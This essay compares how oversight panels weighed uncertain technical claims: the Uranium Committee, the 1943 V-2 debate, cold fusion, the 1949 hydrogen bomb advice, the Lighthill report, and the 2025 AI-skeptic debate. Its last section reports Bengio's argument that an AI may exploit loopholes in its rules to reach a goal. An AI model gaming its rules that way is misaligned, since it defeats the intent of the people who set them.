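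Oliphant went on to Berkeley, where he told Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer what the British knew. Holden (2018), in *The Indiscretion of Mark Oliphant*, concludes from archival records that Oliphant broke secrecy rules to speed up cooperation between Britain and the United States. British officials had drawn up a declaration for scientists to sign before such exchanges. Nobody has found a copy signed by Oliphant, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *How an Australian kick-started the American atomic bomb project* (2018). In September, Lawrence discussed the matter with Conant and Arthur Compton in Chicago, and several people told Bush that the work should go faster.

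The story is true but incomplete. The members of Briggs's own committee, who were supposed to be directing the research, did not see the report while it was in the safe, but Bush and Conant had seen the draft in July, before Oliphant arrived. The official copy reached Conant only on October 3.

It is less clear how long they went without the MAUD report. The Nuclear Museum dates it to March 1941, but Smyth and Gosling both date it to July. Britain and the United States had been exchanging some information since 1940, so Briggs may have received earlier British papers in the spring of 1941. If he did, locking them up did the most harm then, because Compton's reviewers were writing about bombs without the idea of using fast neutrons.

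Keeping the British report from the reviewers had one advantage later. Bush asked Compton for a third review that fall, partly to check the British results, and Compton's group worked without the report. On November 6 the group told the Academy's president that between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235 would make a powerful bomb, and that separating enough of it would cost $50 million to $100 million. Smyth counts the two studies as independent evaluations, which made their agreement stronger evidence. Bush could have had this benefit and still let Briggs's committee read the report, because only the people checking the results needed to work without it.

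Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on October 9, without waiting for the third review, and got permission to expand the research. In December he put the whole program under his supervision. Roosevelt approved the third review in January 1942 with a handwritten note advising Bush to keep it in his own safe.

### Why the Uranium Committee was slow

The best evidence that Briggs doubted the bomb comes from NIST's *World War II Research (1941-45)*, part of a history of the bureau he directed. It says that Briggs was really interested in producing power. In June 1941, a man in New Hampshire wrote to the White House, frightened by talk of enormous atomic energy in private hands. Briggs told him not "to feel unduly alarmed about smashing atoms", since so far it had always used far more energy than it produced. This reply is weak evidence that Briggs doubted the bomb, because the head of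 a secret project could hardly tell a member of the public that his fears were reasonable, and what Briggs wrote was accurate at the time.

Doubt about the bomb was also common among people with far more influence or expertise than Briggs. Fermi said in 1939 that there was little proof they were not "pursuing a chimera". The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Early Atomic Science* describes Bush as skeptical of the "wild notions" of atomic bombs. These men accepted that a chain reaction might be possible, but doubted that it would produce a weapon, or produce one in time to affect the war. Their doubt made small grants and long waits look reasonable, so it explains part of the delay.

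But Bush took the British report to the president within three months, which suggests that stubborn doubt was not the main obstacle. He had needed an argument he could examine, and the American program had not produced one.

Caution about money probably mattered more. Briggs feared an investigation if half a million dollars went to waste, and he would not have gotten much credit for spending it well. His committee was also weak. Until June 1940 it depended on the Army and Navy for funds, and its members met informally. Briggs himself had a large bureau to manage and was in poor health, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Lyman Briggs*. A more forceful chairman with the same doubts might have moved faster.

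Secrecy made each of these problems worse because it kept out the people who could have corrected them. The foreign-born scientists could not sit on the committee, and its members did not see the British work. It is impossible to say how many months of delay each factor caused, but secrecy best explains why the Americans were still discussing slow neutrons after the British had moved on.

The delay did not cause the disaster Szilard feared. Gosling writes that German scientists were little nearer to a bomb at the end of the war than at the beginning. But nobody outside Germany could know that in 1939, so Szilard was right to treat the danger as serious.

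No one on the committee ever made a formal case against the weapon, as some government advisers later did against the hydrogen bomb. Adamson complained but handed over the money. The committee showed its doubts by granting small sums and postponing decisions, which are difficult to argue with.

### The rocket that grew to 100 tons

British intelligence first heard of German military rockets in November 1939, from an anonymous report delivered in Oslo. Its writer knew so much about so many secret projects that some officials suspected a hoax. Much of the report proved accurate, as the British official history describes in *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*. The writer also named Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, where the German army was developing the rocket later known as the V-2. The rocket made its first fully successful flight there on October 3, 1942.

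Agents began reporting the trials a few weeks later. In April 1943, the War Office's intelligence staff took the matter to General Archibald Nye, who consulted two technical advisers and warned the Chiefs of Staff. His paper described a rocket weighing about 9.5 tons, with a warhead of 1.25 tons. The actual V-2 weighed nearly 13 tons, with a warhead of just under 1 ton.

No one in London produced better figures than Nye's for 16 months, but his were largely a lucky guess. They seem to have been based on a solid fuel, while the V-2 burned alcohol and liquid oxygen. The paper also gave the rocket's length as 95 feet, about twice the actual length.

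The Chiefs of Staff wanted one person to lead the investigation, and the job went to Duncan Sandys, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply. On May 14 he tentatively estimated that the rocket weighed 70 tons and carried a warhead of up to 10 tons. Photographs taken over Peenemünde in June showed objects that looked about 38 feet long and 7 feet wide. On June 28 Sandys's next estimate was 60 to 100 tons, with 2 to 8 tons of explosive.

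The estimates got worse as the evidence improved because British experts knew little about liquid fuel. Most assumed the rocket burned cordite, a solid explosive used in guns, and calculated the weight of a rocket that size on that basis. One prisoner of war had said the fuel was alcohol, but other prisoners had made many different claims, and Sandys's experts had no good reason to believe his.

The warhead's size mattered because officials used it to estimate deaths. A 2.5-ton bomb had killed 80 people in a London suburb in February 1941, so the Ministry of Home Security calculated that a 10-ton warhead might kill 600. It estimated that one such rocket an hour for 30 days could in theory kill 108,000 people and seriously injure the same number. That is an average of 150 deaths per rocket, so officials had presumably assumed that some would land in less populated places. They expected evacuation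 and overlapping craters to reduce the total considerably, but still foresaw at least five times the casualties of September 1940, when the Blitz began.

### The meeting of June 29, 1943

Sandys presented his estimate to the Defence Committee (Operations), with Churchill present, and asked for a heavy air raid on Peenemünde. Lord Cherwell, a physicist, minister and Churchill's scientific adviser, argued against believing in the rocket. As Frederick Lindemann, he had once employed Szilard at Oxford. He had taken the atomic bomb seriously, and in August 1941 had reported to Churchill on Britain's substantial progress toward one.

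Cherwell found it hard to believe that the Germans would spend so much effort on such an unwieldy machine, and the rocket didn't fit easily with what British experts thought possible. The rockets in the photographs lay in the open without camouflage. This suggested to him that the Germans wanted the British to see them, and that the rocket story was cover for something real, possibly a flying bomb (a small pilotless aircraft full of explosive).

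Sandys argued that a hoax at Peenemünde would be absurd, because its most likely result was a heavy raid on a valuable research station. Churchill then asked R. V. Jones, the Air Ministry's expert on German science, for his opinion. Jones had made his name in 1940 by detecting the radio beams that guided German bombers. He confirmed that Peenemünde was one of Germany's two most important experimental stations and said that the case for the rocket was rather stronger than his case for the beams had been. He declined to say when the Germans would be ready to fire it.

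This was a good answer to Cherwell because it dealt with his strongest point, the lack of camouflage, and came from someone who could compare the evidence with a past case in which he had been right. The committee chose to bomb Peenemünde as soon as the nights were long enough. It also kept Cherwell's alternative open by telling Sandys to investigate pilotless aircraft, with Jones's help. It did so partly because Cherwell had warned that the rocket might distract attention from other projects, and partly because an agent had recently reported a winged weapon fired from a catapult.

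The members could agree on the raid without agreeing on whether the rocket existed. Forty bombers were lost in the raid, with perhaps 280 men aboard. Suppose the members expected it to prevent a twentieth of the 108,000 deaths, or 5,400. The raid was then worth those losses if the chance that the rocket existed was above about 5%, so even a member who saw a 90% chance of a hoax and a 10% chance of a rocket should have voted for it.

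The same sum gives a different answer for the real V-2. If a warhead a tenth as large killed a tenth as many people, the raid would have prevented 540 deaths and the threshold would have been about 52%. Sandys's mistake about the size made a reasonable decision look much easier than it was. (The calculation counts only British lives and ignores what else the bombers could have been doing.)

### Who was right about what

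| Question | Sandys | Cherwell | Jones | The facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a long-range rocket? | Yes | Probably a hoax | Yes | Yes |
| How heavy was it? | 60 to 100 tons | Doubted that Germany would build one so large | No figure in 1943; about 12 tons in August 1944 | Nearly 13 tons |
| How large was the warhead? | Up to 10 tons in May 1943; 2 to 8 tons of explosive in June | No figure of his own | 3 to 7 tons in July 1944; about 1 ton in August | Just under 1 ton, including 1,650 pounds of explosive |
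| Was there a flying bomb? | Made no claim at the meeting | Possibly, with the rocket as cover | Joined the inquiry into it | Yes, as a separate project |

Sandys was right that the rocket existed, which mattered most for the decision, but he overestimated its weight by a factor of five to eight. Cherwell was wrong to think it was a hoax, though he had good reason to doubt that the Germans had a 60-ton rocket. He also guessed correctly about a flying bomb, which the Germans were testing at Peenemünde. After they began firing it at London in June 1944, it killed about 6,000 people in Britain, more than twice as many as the V-2.

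Cherwell mistakenly treated the rocket's existence and Sandys's description of it as a single claim. Even a good argument against a 60-ton rocket did not rule out a 13-ton one, which the Germans could carry by road and launch from a simple platform. In June he had some excuse, because the only figure he had was 60 to 100 tons.

By October Cherwell had less reason to doubt the rocket. Isaac Lubbock, a British fuel expert, had visited the United States and learned how to pump liquid fuel into a rocket engine. After he returned, ten of the eleven members of a technical committee agreed that a rocket of the size photographed could carry a warhead of one to five tons for 200 miles. Cherwell still said that after the war people would find that the rocket had been "a mare's nest", or an illusion. His objections still assumed a weight of around 60 tons. Some of the people who believed in the rocket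 were still claiming that weight too, and a few days later a group of scientists under another minister declared that a rocket of 60 to 70 tons was quite possible. But to rule out a danger, a doubter has to ask whether a more modest version could work, even if the people giving the warning have not.

Jones has the best record of the three, partly because he declined to answer. In July 1944, while flying bombs were falling on London, ministers wanted a progress report on the rocket sooner than he wanted to write one. Based on craters in Germany and Poland, he suggested a warhead of three to seven tons, several times too large. Less than a month later, he had better evidence and gave the right figure. An oversight body that insists on an estimate will usually get one, so it should also ask how soon the expert expects to revise it.

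### From Peenemünde to London

Britain's Bomber Command attacked Peenemünde with 597 aircraft on the night of August 17, 1943. The raid killed 735 people and damaged many buildings. The Germans gave up their plan to assemble rockets at three factories and moved production underground. They also moved most test launches to Blizna, in Poland.

In his report of August 26, 1943, in *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development*, Sandys recommended bombing only one of two suspicious building sites in northern France right away. He advised against attacking the concrete platforms near Wissant until weapons appeared on them, because nothing conclusive connected them with the rocket. He wanted the building at Watten bombed as soon as possible, because engineers could think of no ordinary purpose for it and the Germans had put it where Allied aircraft could easily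 reach it. The next day, 185 American bombers attacked it. The Germans had in fact meant to store, fuel and launch rockets there.

It is hard to say how much time the raids gained. The Germans had hoped to open fire around the end of 1943 but did not begin until September 1944. But their rocket also had serious faults. By mid-March 1944, crews at Blizna had tried to launch 57 rockets, of which 26 took off and 4 reached the target area. The V-2 would have been late even if Cherwell had won the argument in June, though perhaps not as late.

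The mistake about the rocket's weight also led British experts to decide that it would need something like a giant mortar to launch, and the search for mortars wasted a great deal of effort. Other precautions did not depend on the rocket's size. By the fall of 1943, officials had plans to move 100,000 people out of London and had stocked extra shelters.

The correct figures came from wreckage and captured documents. A stray V-2 landed in Sweden on June 13, 1944, and the British took the pieces to Britain. In July, the head of a Polish intelligence network cycled about 200 miles with rocket parts to meet an Allied plane. Jones reexamined the evidence on the assumption that the rocket used liquid oxygen, and on August 10 he reported that it weighed about 12 tons and carried a warhead of about 1 ton. According to the official history's later chapter, *The Long-Range Rocket*, some of those who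 had made earlier estimates disputed his figures until engineers reconstructed the Swedish rocket and confirmed them.

The first V-2 to hit Britain fell on Chiswick, in west London, at 6:40 p.m. on September 8, 1944. It killed three people and seriously injured ten. Another landed near Epping 16 seconds later and hurt nobody. The British counted 27 rockets in the first ten days or so, about a ninth of the rate in the ministry's calculation. By the following March, V-2s had killed a little over 2,700 people in Britain. That was between two and three deaths for each rocket that arrived, compared with the 150 that officials had assumed.

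### Why the argument over the rocket led to action

The two committees differed most in who held the evidence. In Washington, nearly everything went through Briggs, and people who objected to his pace had to get around him through personal connections. Szilard turned to Einstein and Sachs, and Lawrence to Karl Compton. Oliphant, who had no such connections in Washington, flew to California and broke the secrecy rules.

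In London, several offices had the same intelligence and disagreed about what to do with it. Jones and his colleagues at the Air Ministry wanted to learn more before they alarmed anyone. The War Office's staff thought the danger was too serious to keep to themselves and went to Nye. If only Jones had had the reports, ministers would have heard about the rocket later. What they heard might also have been more accurate, since he relied on evidence from Germany, while the wild estimates came from British experts reasoning from what British technology could do. But an early warning was worth more than an accurate one. Even a competent and careful expert can delay a warning for good reasons, so it is unwise to give any one expert sole control over it.

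Cherwell also made his case in front of people who could answer it. He had enough influence over Churchill that he might have stopped the raid privately, and Sandys would then have had no chance to point out that a hoax that invited bombing made no sense. The open argument also helped where Cherwell was right, because it added the flying bomb to the committee's list of things to investigate. The doubters on Briggs's committee, by contrast, never had to give their reasons, and its keenest advocates lost their places.

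Finally, the Defence Committee acted while its members still disagreed. Cherwell remained unconvinced in October, when the ministers approved more raids and agreed to tell the House of Commons about the rocket in a secret session. The Uranium Committee, by contrast, usually waited for one result before recommending the next step. This kept spending low, but some steps could have been taken at the same time. By the third review, a few hundred thousand dollars had gone into a question that would soon justify spending hundreds of times as much.

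Procedure can't explain the whole difference. By June 1943, Britain had been at war for almost four years, and its bombers were ready to fly. The United States was at peace the whole time Briggs was in charge, and the weapon he was considering would need new industries. Churchill attended the June 29 meeting, whereas Roosevelt never attended the Uranium Committee. Although the British heard both sides, they argued about the rocket's weight for more than a year and got it right only when they had pieces of one to examine.

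Sharing the evidence widely helped again at the end. On August 27, 1944, Jones sent a full description of the V-2 to every department and command likely to need it. On September 6, as Allied armies advanced through Belgium, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff decided that London need no longer expect rocket attacks. An intelligence officer at the headquarters of Britain's air defenses noticed that the rocket's known range still allowed the Germans to hit London from the western Netherlands. His chief passed the objection to the air marshal in command. The officer was right, although nobody could stop a V-2 in flight. On September 8, the Germans launched the first ones at London from the outskirts of The Hague.

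## When doubters restrained inflated claims

Lord Cherwell doubted a rocket that existed, but doubters on other panels have faced claims that were false or that promised far more than anyone had shown. They helped mostly through what they asked for, whatever they privately believed.

A doubter can ask whether anyone outside the inventor's laboratory has gotten the same result, and what result would prove the advocates wrong. It also helps to separate what a demonstration showed from what its makers say will follow. For example, they might demonstrate a program that answers questions about toy blocks and promise a machine that can talk about anything.

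The advocates' answer to that last request determines how much a failed test counts against them. Suppose one laboratory in ten would mistakenly report an effect that isn't real. If the advocates say that a proper experiment should work 80% of the time, a failure is 4.5 times as likely if they are wrong as if they are right (90% against 20%). If they say it should work only 20% of the time, a failure is 1.125 times as likely if they are wrong (90% against 80%). It then takes about 13 failures to count as much against them as one would at 80%, and advocates who never give a figure can explain away any number of failures.

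### Cold fusion in 1989

In March 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann of the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. They had used a palladium electrode to pass an electric current through heavy water, which contains a heavy form of hydrogen called deuterium. They claimed to have measured more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. Fusion powers the sun and normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees, so a cheap tabletop version would have transformed the world's energy supply. The equipment was simple, and scientists began trying to repeat the experiment within hours.

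US Energy Secretary James Watkins asked his Energy Research Advisory Board to look into cold fusion. The board's panel of scientists visited laboratories, held five public meetings and collected results from anyone who would send them. The board published the panel's findings in November 1989 in *Cold Fusion Research*.

Of the groups that had written papers, 5 reported excess heat and 13 found none. Of those that sent in unpublished results, 11 had seen excess heat, or bursts of it, in some cells and 13 had not. The combined count of 16 to 26 settled little, because the 16 groups might have had a skill the others lacked. So the panel looked at how the heat measurements could go wrong.

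In most of the experiments, the current split the water into gases, which escaped and carried energy away, so experimenters subtracted 1.527 volts times the current from the electrical input. A cell running at 4 volts and 1 amp uses 4 watts, about 1.5 of which go into splitting the water, so 2.5 watts should appear as heat. But if the gases recombine inside the cell, the 1.5 watts also come back as heat. The experimenter then reports an excess of nearly 40% of the input, although the cell has produced no new energy. Most of the claimed excesses were well below what full recombination would produce. Most experimenters who closed their cells and recombined the gases on purpose found no excess.

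Advocates blamed the failures on the wrong palladium, too little current or too short a wait. The panel found that these explanations didn't fit the successes. Groups had reported heat with palladium from several suppliers, with weaker currents than many failed experiments had used, and sometimes within a few hours. When groups that reported heat gave their cells or materials to other laboratories, those laboratories usually could not confirm it. During its visits, the panel never saw a cell that anyone claimed was producing excess heat at the time.

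The best evidence against fusion was the lack of neutrons. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they nearly always produce either a neutron and 3.27 million electron volts of energy, or tritium (a still heavier form of hydrogen) and 4.03 million electron volts. At those energies, a single watt of heat requires about 1.7 trillion fusions every second, and roughly half of them should give off a neutron. Neutrons are much easier to detect than a little extra warmth, yet Pons and Fleischmann's own neutron count was a billion times too low for the heat they claimed.

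Theory supported the same conclusion. Palladium absorbs a great deal of deuterium, but the atoms sit more than twice as far apart in it as they do in the molecules of ordinary deuterium gas. Some people had hoped that palladium squeezed them close enough to fuse. The panel calculated that even in the gas, an amount of deuterium as heavy as the sun would produce about one fusion a year.

The panel still did not declare cold fusion disproved. Even the strongest proponents of cold fusion admitted that the experiments worked inconsistently and that they didn't know why, so anyone could dismiss a negative result as an experiment that hadn't worked. Some sudden bursts of heat also remained unexplained. The panel advised against any special program or research center, but was "sympathetic toward modest support" for careful experiments through normal funding. It also said that anyone claiming fusion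 should measure the heat and the fusion products in the same cell at the same time, which would commit advocates to a prediction that could fail.

The panel's neutrality is open to question. One member, Mark Wrighton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, belonged to a group whose negative result the panel was weighing. *Advisers Urge Halting Federal 'Cold Fusion' Research*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that a draft had already reached the same advice in July, four months after the announcement. But 12 other groups with papers had also found nothing, and the absence of neutrons did not depend on whether anyone was impartial.

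The Department of Energy accepted the advice in March 1990, though researchers could still apply for ordinary grants. In the department's *Approval of Department's Response to the Energy Research Advisory Board's Report* (1990), the acting research director, James Decker, praised both the panel's "healthy skepticism" and its desire to explore what remained unexplained.

Later reviewers reached much the same conclusion as the panel. Four American and Canadian scientists examined the Utah experiments and found evidence of excess heat but no proof that fusion had caused it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Review Panel Finds No Proof of Cold Fusion*. The department held a second review between March and December 2004, according to Greco's *Review of 1989 and 2004 DOE Reports* (2021). Econologie's *Cold fusion has stalled, according to the DOE* reports that 18 experts in that review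 saw little progress in 15 years, especially in making the experiments repeatable.

The 1989 advice would have been reasonable even if cold fusion had been real. Americans had already spent several tens of millions of dollars on these experiments in about half a year. Anyone with a promising result could get money for another experiment, so a mistaken refusal would only have delayed the technology.

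### The hydrogen bomb advice of 1949

In the fall of 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee met in Washington on October 29 and 30 under Robert Oppenheimer. All eight members present advised against the effort, although these doubters thought the bomb would probably work.

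The proposed weapon, the Super, would use an atomic bomb to set off fusion in deuterium. Deuterium is hard to ignite, so the designers expected to need tritium to help start the reaction. The General Advisory Committee (1949) warned that nobody understood how the materials would behave at the temperatures and pressures involved. The committee thought that theory couldn't settle the matter and that no experiment short of exploding a bomb would help much. It might take many tests to find a design that worked or to establish that none existed.

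This resembles the trouble with cold fusion, since a failed test would count against only one model and advocates could propose another. But unlike the cold fusion advocates, the committee gave a figure. It thought "an imaginative and concerted attack" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years.

The committee was less sure that the weapon would be worth having. It expected a Super to release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as existing atomic bombs but to damage only 20 to 100 times the area. Those figures fit a rule of thumb that the area damaged by blast grows with the two-thirds power of the energy, so 1,000 times the energy damages 100 times the area. The Super might cost more or less than ordinary atomic bombs for each unit of area destroyed.

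The advice was mainly moral. Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wrote that the Super "might become a weapon of genocide" and that the country should never produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi had disagreed in 1939 about whether a ten percent chance of a chain reaction was remote, but they signed a separate statement together, calling the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the United States to invite other nations to renounce it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect any test that broke the pledge. Both groups believed the American stock of atomic bombs was enough to respond to a Soviet Super.

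In the same document, these people asked for more nuclear material and for atomic bombs suited to the battlefield, so they did not dislike weapons in general. They also urged that "projects should not be dismissed because they are expensive", at least until someone had estimated the expense.

President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. During the following year, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others calculated that the Super would need far more tritium than its supporters had hoped, and that the deuterium would probably not keep burning even if it ignited. The committee's technical doubts about that design had been sound. Early in 1951, however, Ulam and Edward Teller found a different design, in which radiation from an atomic bomb squeezes a separate package of fusion fuel before it ignites. The United States tested a device based on this design on November 1, 1952. It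 exploded with the force of about ten million tons of TNT and destroyed the island it stood on.

The test came three years after the advice, and the committee had thought success within five years more likely than not. Its members were less accurate about smaller hydrogen bombs. They saw "no chance" that these would be an economical alternative to atomic bombs, but the Teller–Ulam design made compact weapons practical, and they came to fill the American arsenal. The majority had also thought it by no means certain that the Soviets would have a Super within a decade, but the Soviet Union tested its own two-stage bomb in 1955.

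Oppenheimer's own views changed with the design. At a hearing in 1954, he called the 1949 program "a tortured thing" and the 1951 program "technically so sweet" that one could not argue against it. This is odd, because the moral objection didn't depend on how the bomb worked and, if anything, became more pressing once the weapon was sure to exist. It seems that the case against the bomb had relied partly on technical doubt, and weakened when the doubt went away. An oversight body that objects to a technology on moral grounds should be careful about also arguing that it probably won't work.

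### The Lighthill report

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council was getting more and more requests to fund AI. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent about two months reading about the field and writing to researchers. He worked 39 days and charged £491.40, according to the notes in *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020).

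The council published Lighthill's survey with several replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into practical automation (A), computer models of the brain and nervous system (C), and a category between them (B, for "bridge" and "building robots"), which covered attempts to mimic human abilities such as conversation and everyday problem solving. He thought A and C had produced some respectable work, but he found B deeply disappointing. Since B was supposed to hold AI together as a subject, he doubted that such a subject existed.

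Lighthill's main technical argument concerned the "combinatorial explosion". A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a program that examines every possibility must consider about 1.5 million sequences to look four moves ahead, and nearly 2 billion to look six ahead. A computer 1,000 times as fast can look only about two moves further, one by each player. Programs avoided this problem only when people had built in a great deal of knowledge about the particular task, and Lighthill credited the intelligence to those people.

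Lighthill applied the same argument to the most impressive demonstration of the day, Terry Winograd's program for talking about colored blocks on an imaginary table. He admired the program greatly, but a large computer could only just hold a slow conversation about the blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent anyone from extending the method to a much wider world.

These criticisms were largely right about the programs of 1972. Scientists had written to Lighthill that machines might reach human-level general intelligence in the 1980s and surpass people by 2000. He replied that such systems were unrealistic in the 20th century, and none were built in that time. He declined to predict anything after 2000 because he thought such predictions were too uncertain to guide research decisions. People who cite him as dismissing AI forever tend to leave this out.

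Lam (1990), a former civil servant, checked Lighthill's verdicts one by one in *Lighthill 17 years on* and thought that more of them were probably right than wrong. The last column of the table updates the comparison.

| Task | Lighthill in 1972 | Lam in 1990 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading printed text | Good progress, but surprisingly hard | Products on sale | Routine |
| Reading handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Mostly still true, except for checking signatures | Banks had machines reading handwritten checks in the 1990s |
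| Recognizing ordinary speech | Large sums "wholly wasted" | Prototypes, but no product for continuous speech | Routine on phones |
| Translating text | Very little useful result, and a poor outlook | Usable after editing | Routine |

Lighthill was too pessimistic about handwriting even within the 25 years his forecast covered. He saw that programs worked only when people supplied the knowledge, and his larger mistake was to expect this to continue. Lam pointed out that Lighthill had not foreseen the commercial neural networks of the late 1980s, which learn from examples. In 2017 a DeepMind program that was given only the rules of chess played against itself, learned which positions to ignore, and became better than any human.

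The best-known reply at the time came from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, he objected that Lighthill's three categories left out what AI researchers were mainly trying to do, which was to study how any mind or machine solves problems. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, made much the same point in the council's own volume and said that category B should stand for basic research. McCarthy added that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion all along. Lighthill had praised an ordinary automatic landing system as better than anything AI had to offer. McCarthy answered that it worked because radio signals guided the plane to a clear runway, and that landing on a dirt strip with cows on it would be a different problem.

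McCarthy was just as hard on his own field. He wrote that much of its work had "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would get a computer to do something new and publish the fact, without explaining how the program worked or what anyone could learn from it. He also complained that inventors of general schemes had published predictions that failed. Such predictions were difficult, as one of his own bets shows. He bet £250 that chess programs would get beyond the level of an experienced amateur by 1978, and lost. The world champion lost to a computer in 1997.

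The two men also disagreed about when to give up on a hard problem. McCarthy (1990) recalled telling Lighthill, in a debate the BBC filmed, that scientists had studied turbulence for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too, but the BBC cut the exchange. Other researchers kept working on it and made considerable advances, and in September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe such flows.

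According to the introduction to an online edition, the report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and their funders, which lasted almost a decade. Funding fell, though it is unclear by how much. The University of Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018) describes how large-scale funding returned with the £350 million Alvey program, which ran from 1983 to 1990. Japan had already started a large program of its own when Alvey began.

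One man's survey had this much effect partly because of how committees work. Lam had served on a government research board and a jury at about the same time. In both, well-meaning people who did not know what to think stayed quiet until someone offered a strong opinion, and then they supported it. He thought Lighthill's survey had the same effect, especially on the great majority who had not read it. They knew only that it was against AI, although Lighthill had supported much of the field.

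The survey was also less independent than it looked. Agar found that the council had given Lighthill a preliminary steer, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls it "quite a strong steer" about what the council expected him to find. Lighthill had also believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, so a field that studied intelligence for its own sake was unlikely to please him. None of this makes his criticisms wrong, but the council could have learned more by asking a second outsider with different tastes.

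### From one design to the next

These cases suggest that a doubter can often judge the design at hand correctly but then wrongly apply that judgment to designs nobody has thought of yet. The Super of 1949 probably would not have worked, and the programs of 1972 could not have grown into general intelligence, but people later built hydrogen bombs and conversational machines using other designs. Cherwell made a similar mistake when he treated arguments against a 60-ton rocket as arguments against any rocket.

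The strongest objection to cold fusion applied whatever the shape of the cell or the source of the palladium, because fusion by any known reaction has to leave fusion products in proportion to the heat. Lighthill's argument about the combinatorial explosion applied only to programs that search without having learned where to look, though it sounded just as general. So a committee should ask whether the reason for a doubt would still hold if the method changed.

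It can be hard to tell in advance whether a claim is inflated. In 1949 some of the best physicists in the world thought that a hydrogen bomb would "in overwhelming probability" need tritium as a separate ingredient, but later designers made most of the tritium inside the bomb from lithium. Three well-documented cases are also too few to show how often doubters restrain inflated claims.

### The case for skeptics in the AI safety debate

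Several writers argued in 2025 that discussions of AI risk needed more doubters. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, the artist and researcher Salvaggio (2025) compares being a skeptic at an AGI conference to attending a service of someone else's faith. He describes the people there as well-meaning experts who have stopped asking one another for evidence. In the policy discussions he has joined, people who raise doubts apologize for sounding like skeptics.

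Milton Mueller, who studies technology policy at Georgia Tech, called AGI an illusion in an article the same year. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more moderate case in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity did, but expect its adoption to take decades, with people staying in control throughout.

Bengio answered many such arguments in 2024, before these three works appeared, so his replies do not address those works directly. The skeptics' premises are separate claims, and the evidence from 2026 affects them differently.

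Salvaggio thinks the evidence for AGI is flimsy because it consists largely of extrapolation and personal anecdotes. He also thinks people mistake smoother language and better product design for better reasoning. Bengio responds to claims like these by arguing that a machine's abilities matter, whether or not its intelligence is "true", and that those abilities have been growing for decades. He complains that skeptics talk as though AI will stay at its current level.

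On this premise, the evidence so far strongly favors Bengio. Salvaggio called the machine "hopelessly stupid" in October 2025, and within a year AI agents had solved Navier–Stokes. Polished language can't explain that result, because good writing doesn't make a bad proof valid. Salvaggio had based his view partly on his work as an artist who explores AI's glitches, which was good evidence about the systems he had used but poor evidence about later ones.

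Mueller's objection is harder to test because he doubts that "general" intelligence is a coherent idea for a machine, and no list of achievements could refute that. Bengio would reply that the danger does not require generality. AI would only need to match the best people at AI research, since a company could then run hundreds of thousands of copies and improve its systems much faster. An oversight body can accept Mueller's point and still ask what a model can do in a virology laboratory or on a computer network.

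Mueller also argues that people who fear AGI wrongly assume machines have goals of their own. Bengio's more detailed answer is that an AI can defeat the purpose of its rules without any desires, if people give it a goal and the written rules are imperfect. When the goal is hard to reach within the rules, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it may find one that follows only the letter of the rules, much as a company's lawyers look for loopholes in a tax law. The results of 2026 weaken the assurance that a person directs each step. METR estimates that Anthropic's Mythos preview could usually complete three-hour software tasks, which involve a great many steps. These results do not prove that AIs' use of loopholes will lead to disaster.

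Narayanan and Kapoor's central premise is that abilities turn into effects slowly, because companies have to build products, workers have to learn to use them, and hospitals and airlines have good reasons to wait. This part of the skeptics' case has held up best. It is consistent with the three hours Basil Halperin spent supervising GPT-5.6 and with the Active Site trial, in which models did not measurably help novices complete the laboratory work. However, the leading AI companies earned almost twice as much in 2025 as even enthusiasts had predicted, which is some evidence against it.

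But slow adoption protects people only from harms that need wide adoption. If hospitals take 20 years to trust an AI, it can't injure many patients in the meantime. A single group could still misuse the same model on the day of its release, and a company could use an AI to speed up its own research before anyone else adopts it. Bengio adds that laws and treaties also take years, so a government that waits for the effects to appear may start too late.

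Salvaggio also says that policymakers should concentrate on the most likely harms, such as biased automated decisions, which are already happening. But under the expected-harm rule, a less likely harm can matter more if it is large enough. Bengio denies that worry about catastrophes competes with work on present harms. He says nobody asks people to stop discussing climate change because it distracts from child labor. His comparison is a little too easy, because a small agency has to choose what its staff will work on this month. This dispute is about how officials spend their time, so new AI achievements can't settle it.

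Oversight bodies should take most seriously the premise that belief in AGI is itself dangerous. Salvaggio thinks that if people hear that superhuman AI is six to ten years away, they will assume today's systems are more reliable than they are and use them where they should not. The Active Site trial gives him some support, since several novices followed a model's bad advice and used the wrong materials. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but people also trust them more, so the danger may not shrink as models improve. Bengio concedes that the systems of 2024 reasoned inconsistently. Someone can believe that AI will soon be very powerful and still refuse to let the current version run a benefits office.

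Finally, Salvaggio argues that talk of AGI draws attention away from AI companies. He says people discuss laws to stop AGI from controlling society but neglect how the companies might control it. He would rather they studied the Chevrolet Corvair, a car whose design got ahead of its safety and led to changes in how manufacturers built cars. His criticism may be true of the meetings he attended, but people can worry about AGI and still pay attention to the companies. Bengio worries a great deal about AGI, and he also accuses the industry's lobbyists of weakening laws and wants governments to put independent scientists and members of the public on company boards.

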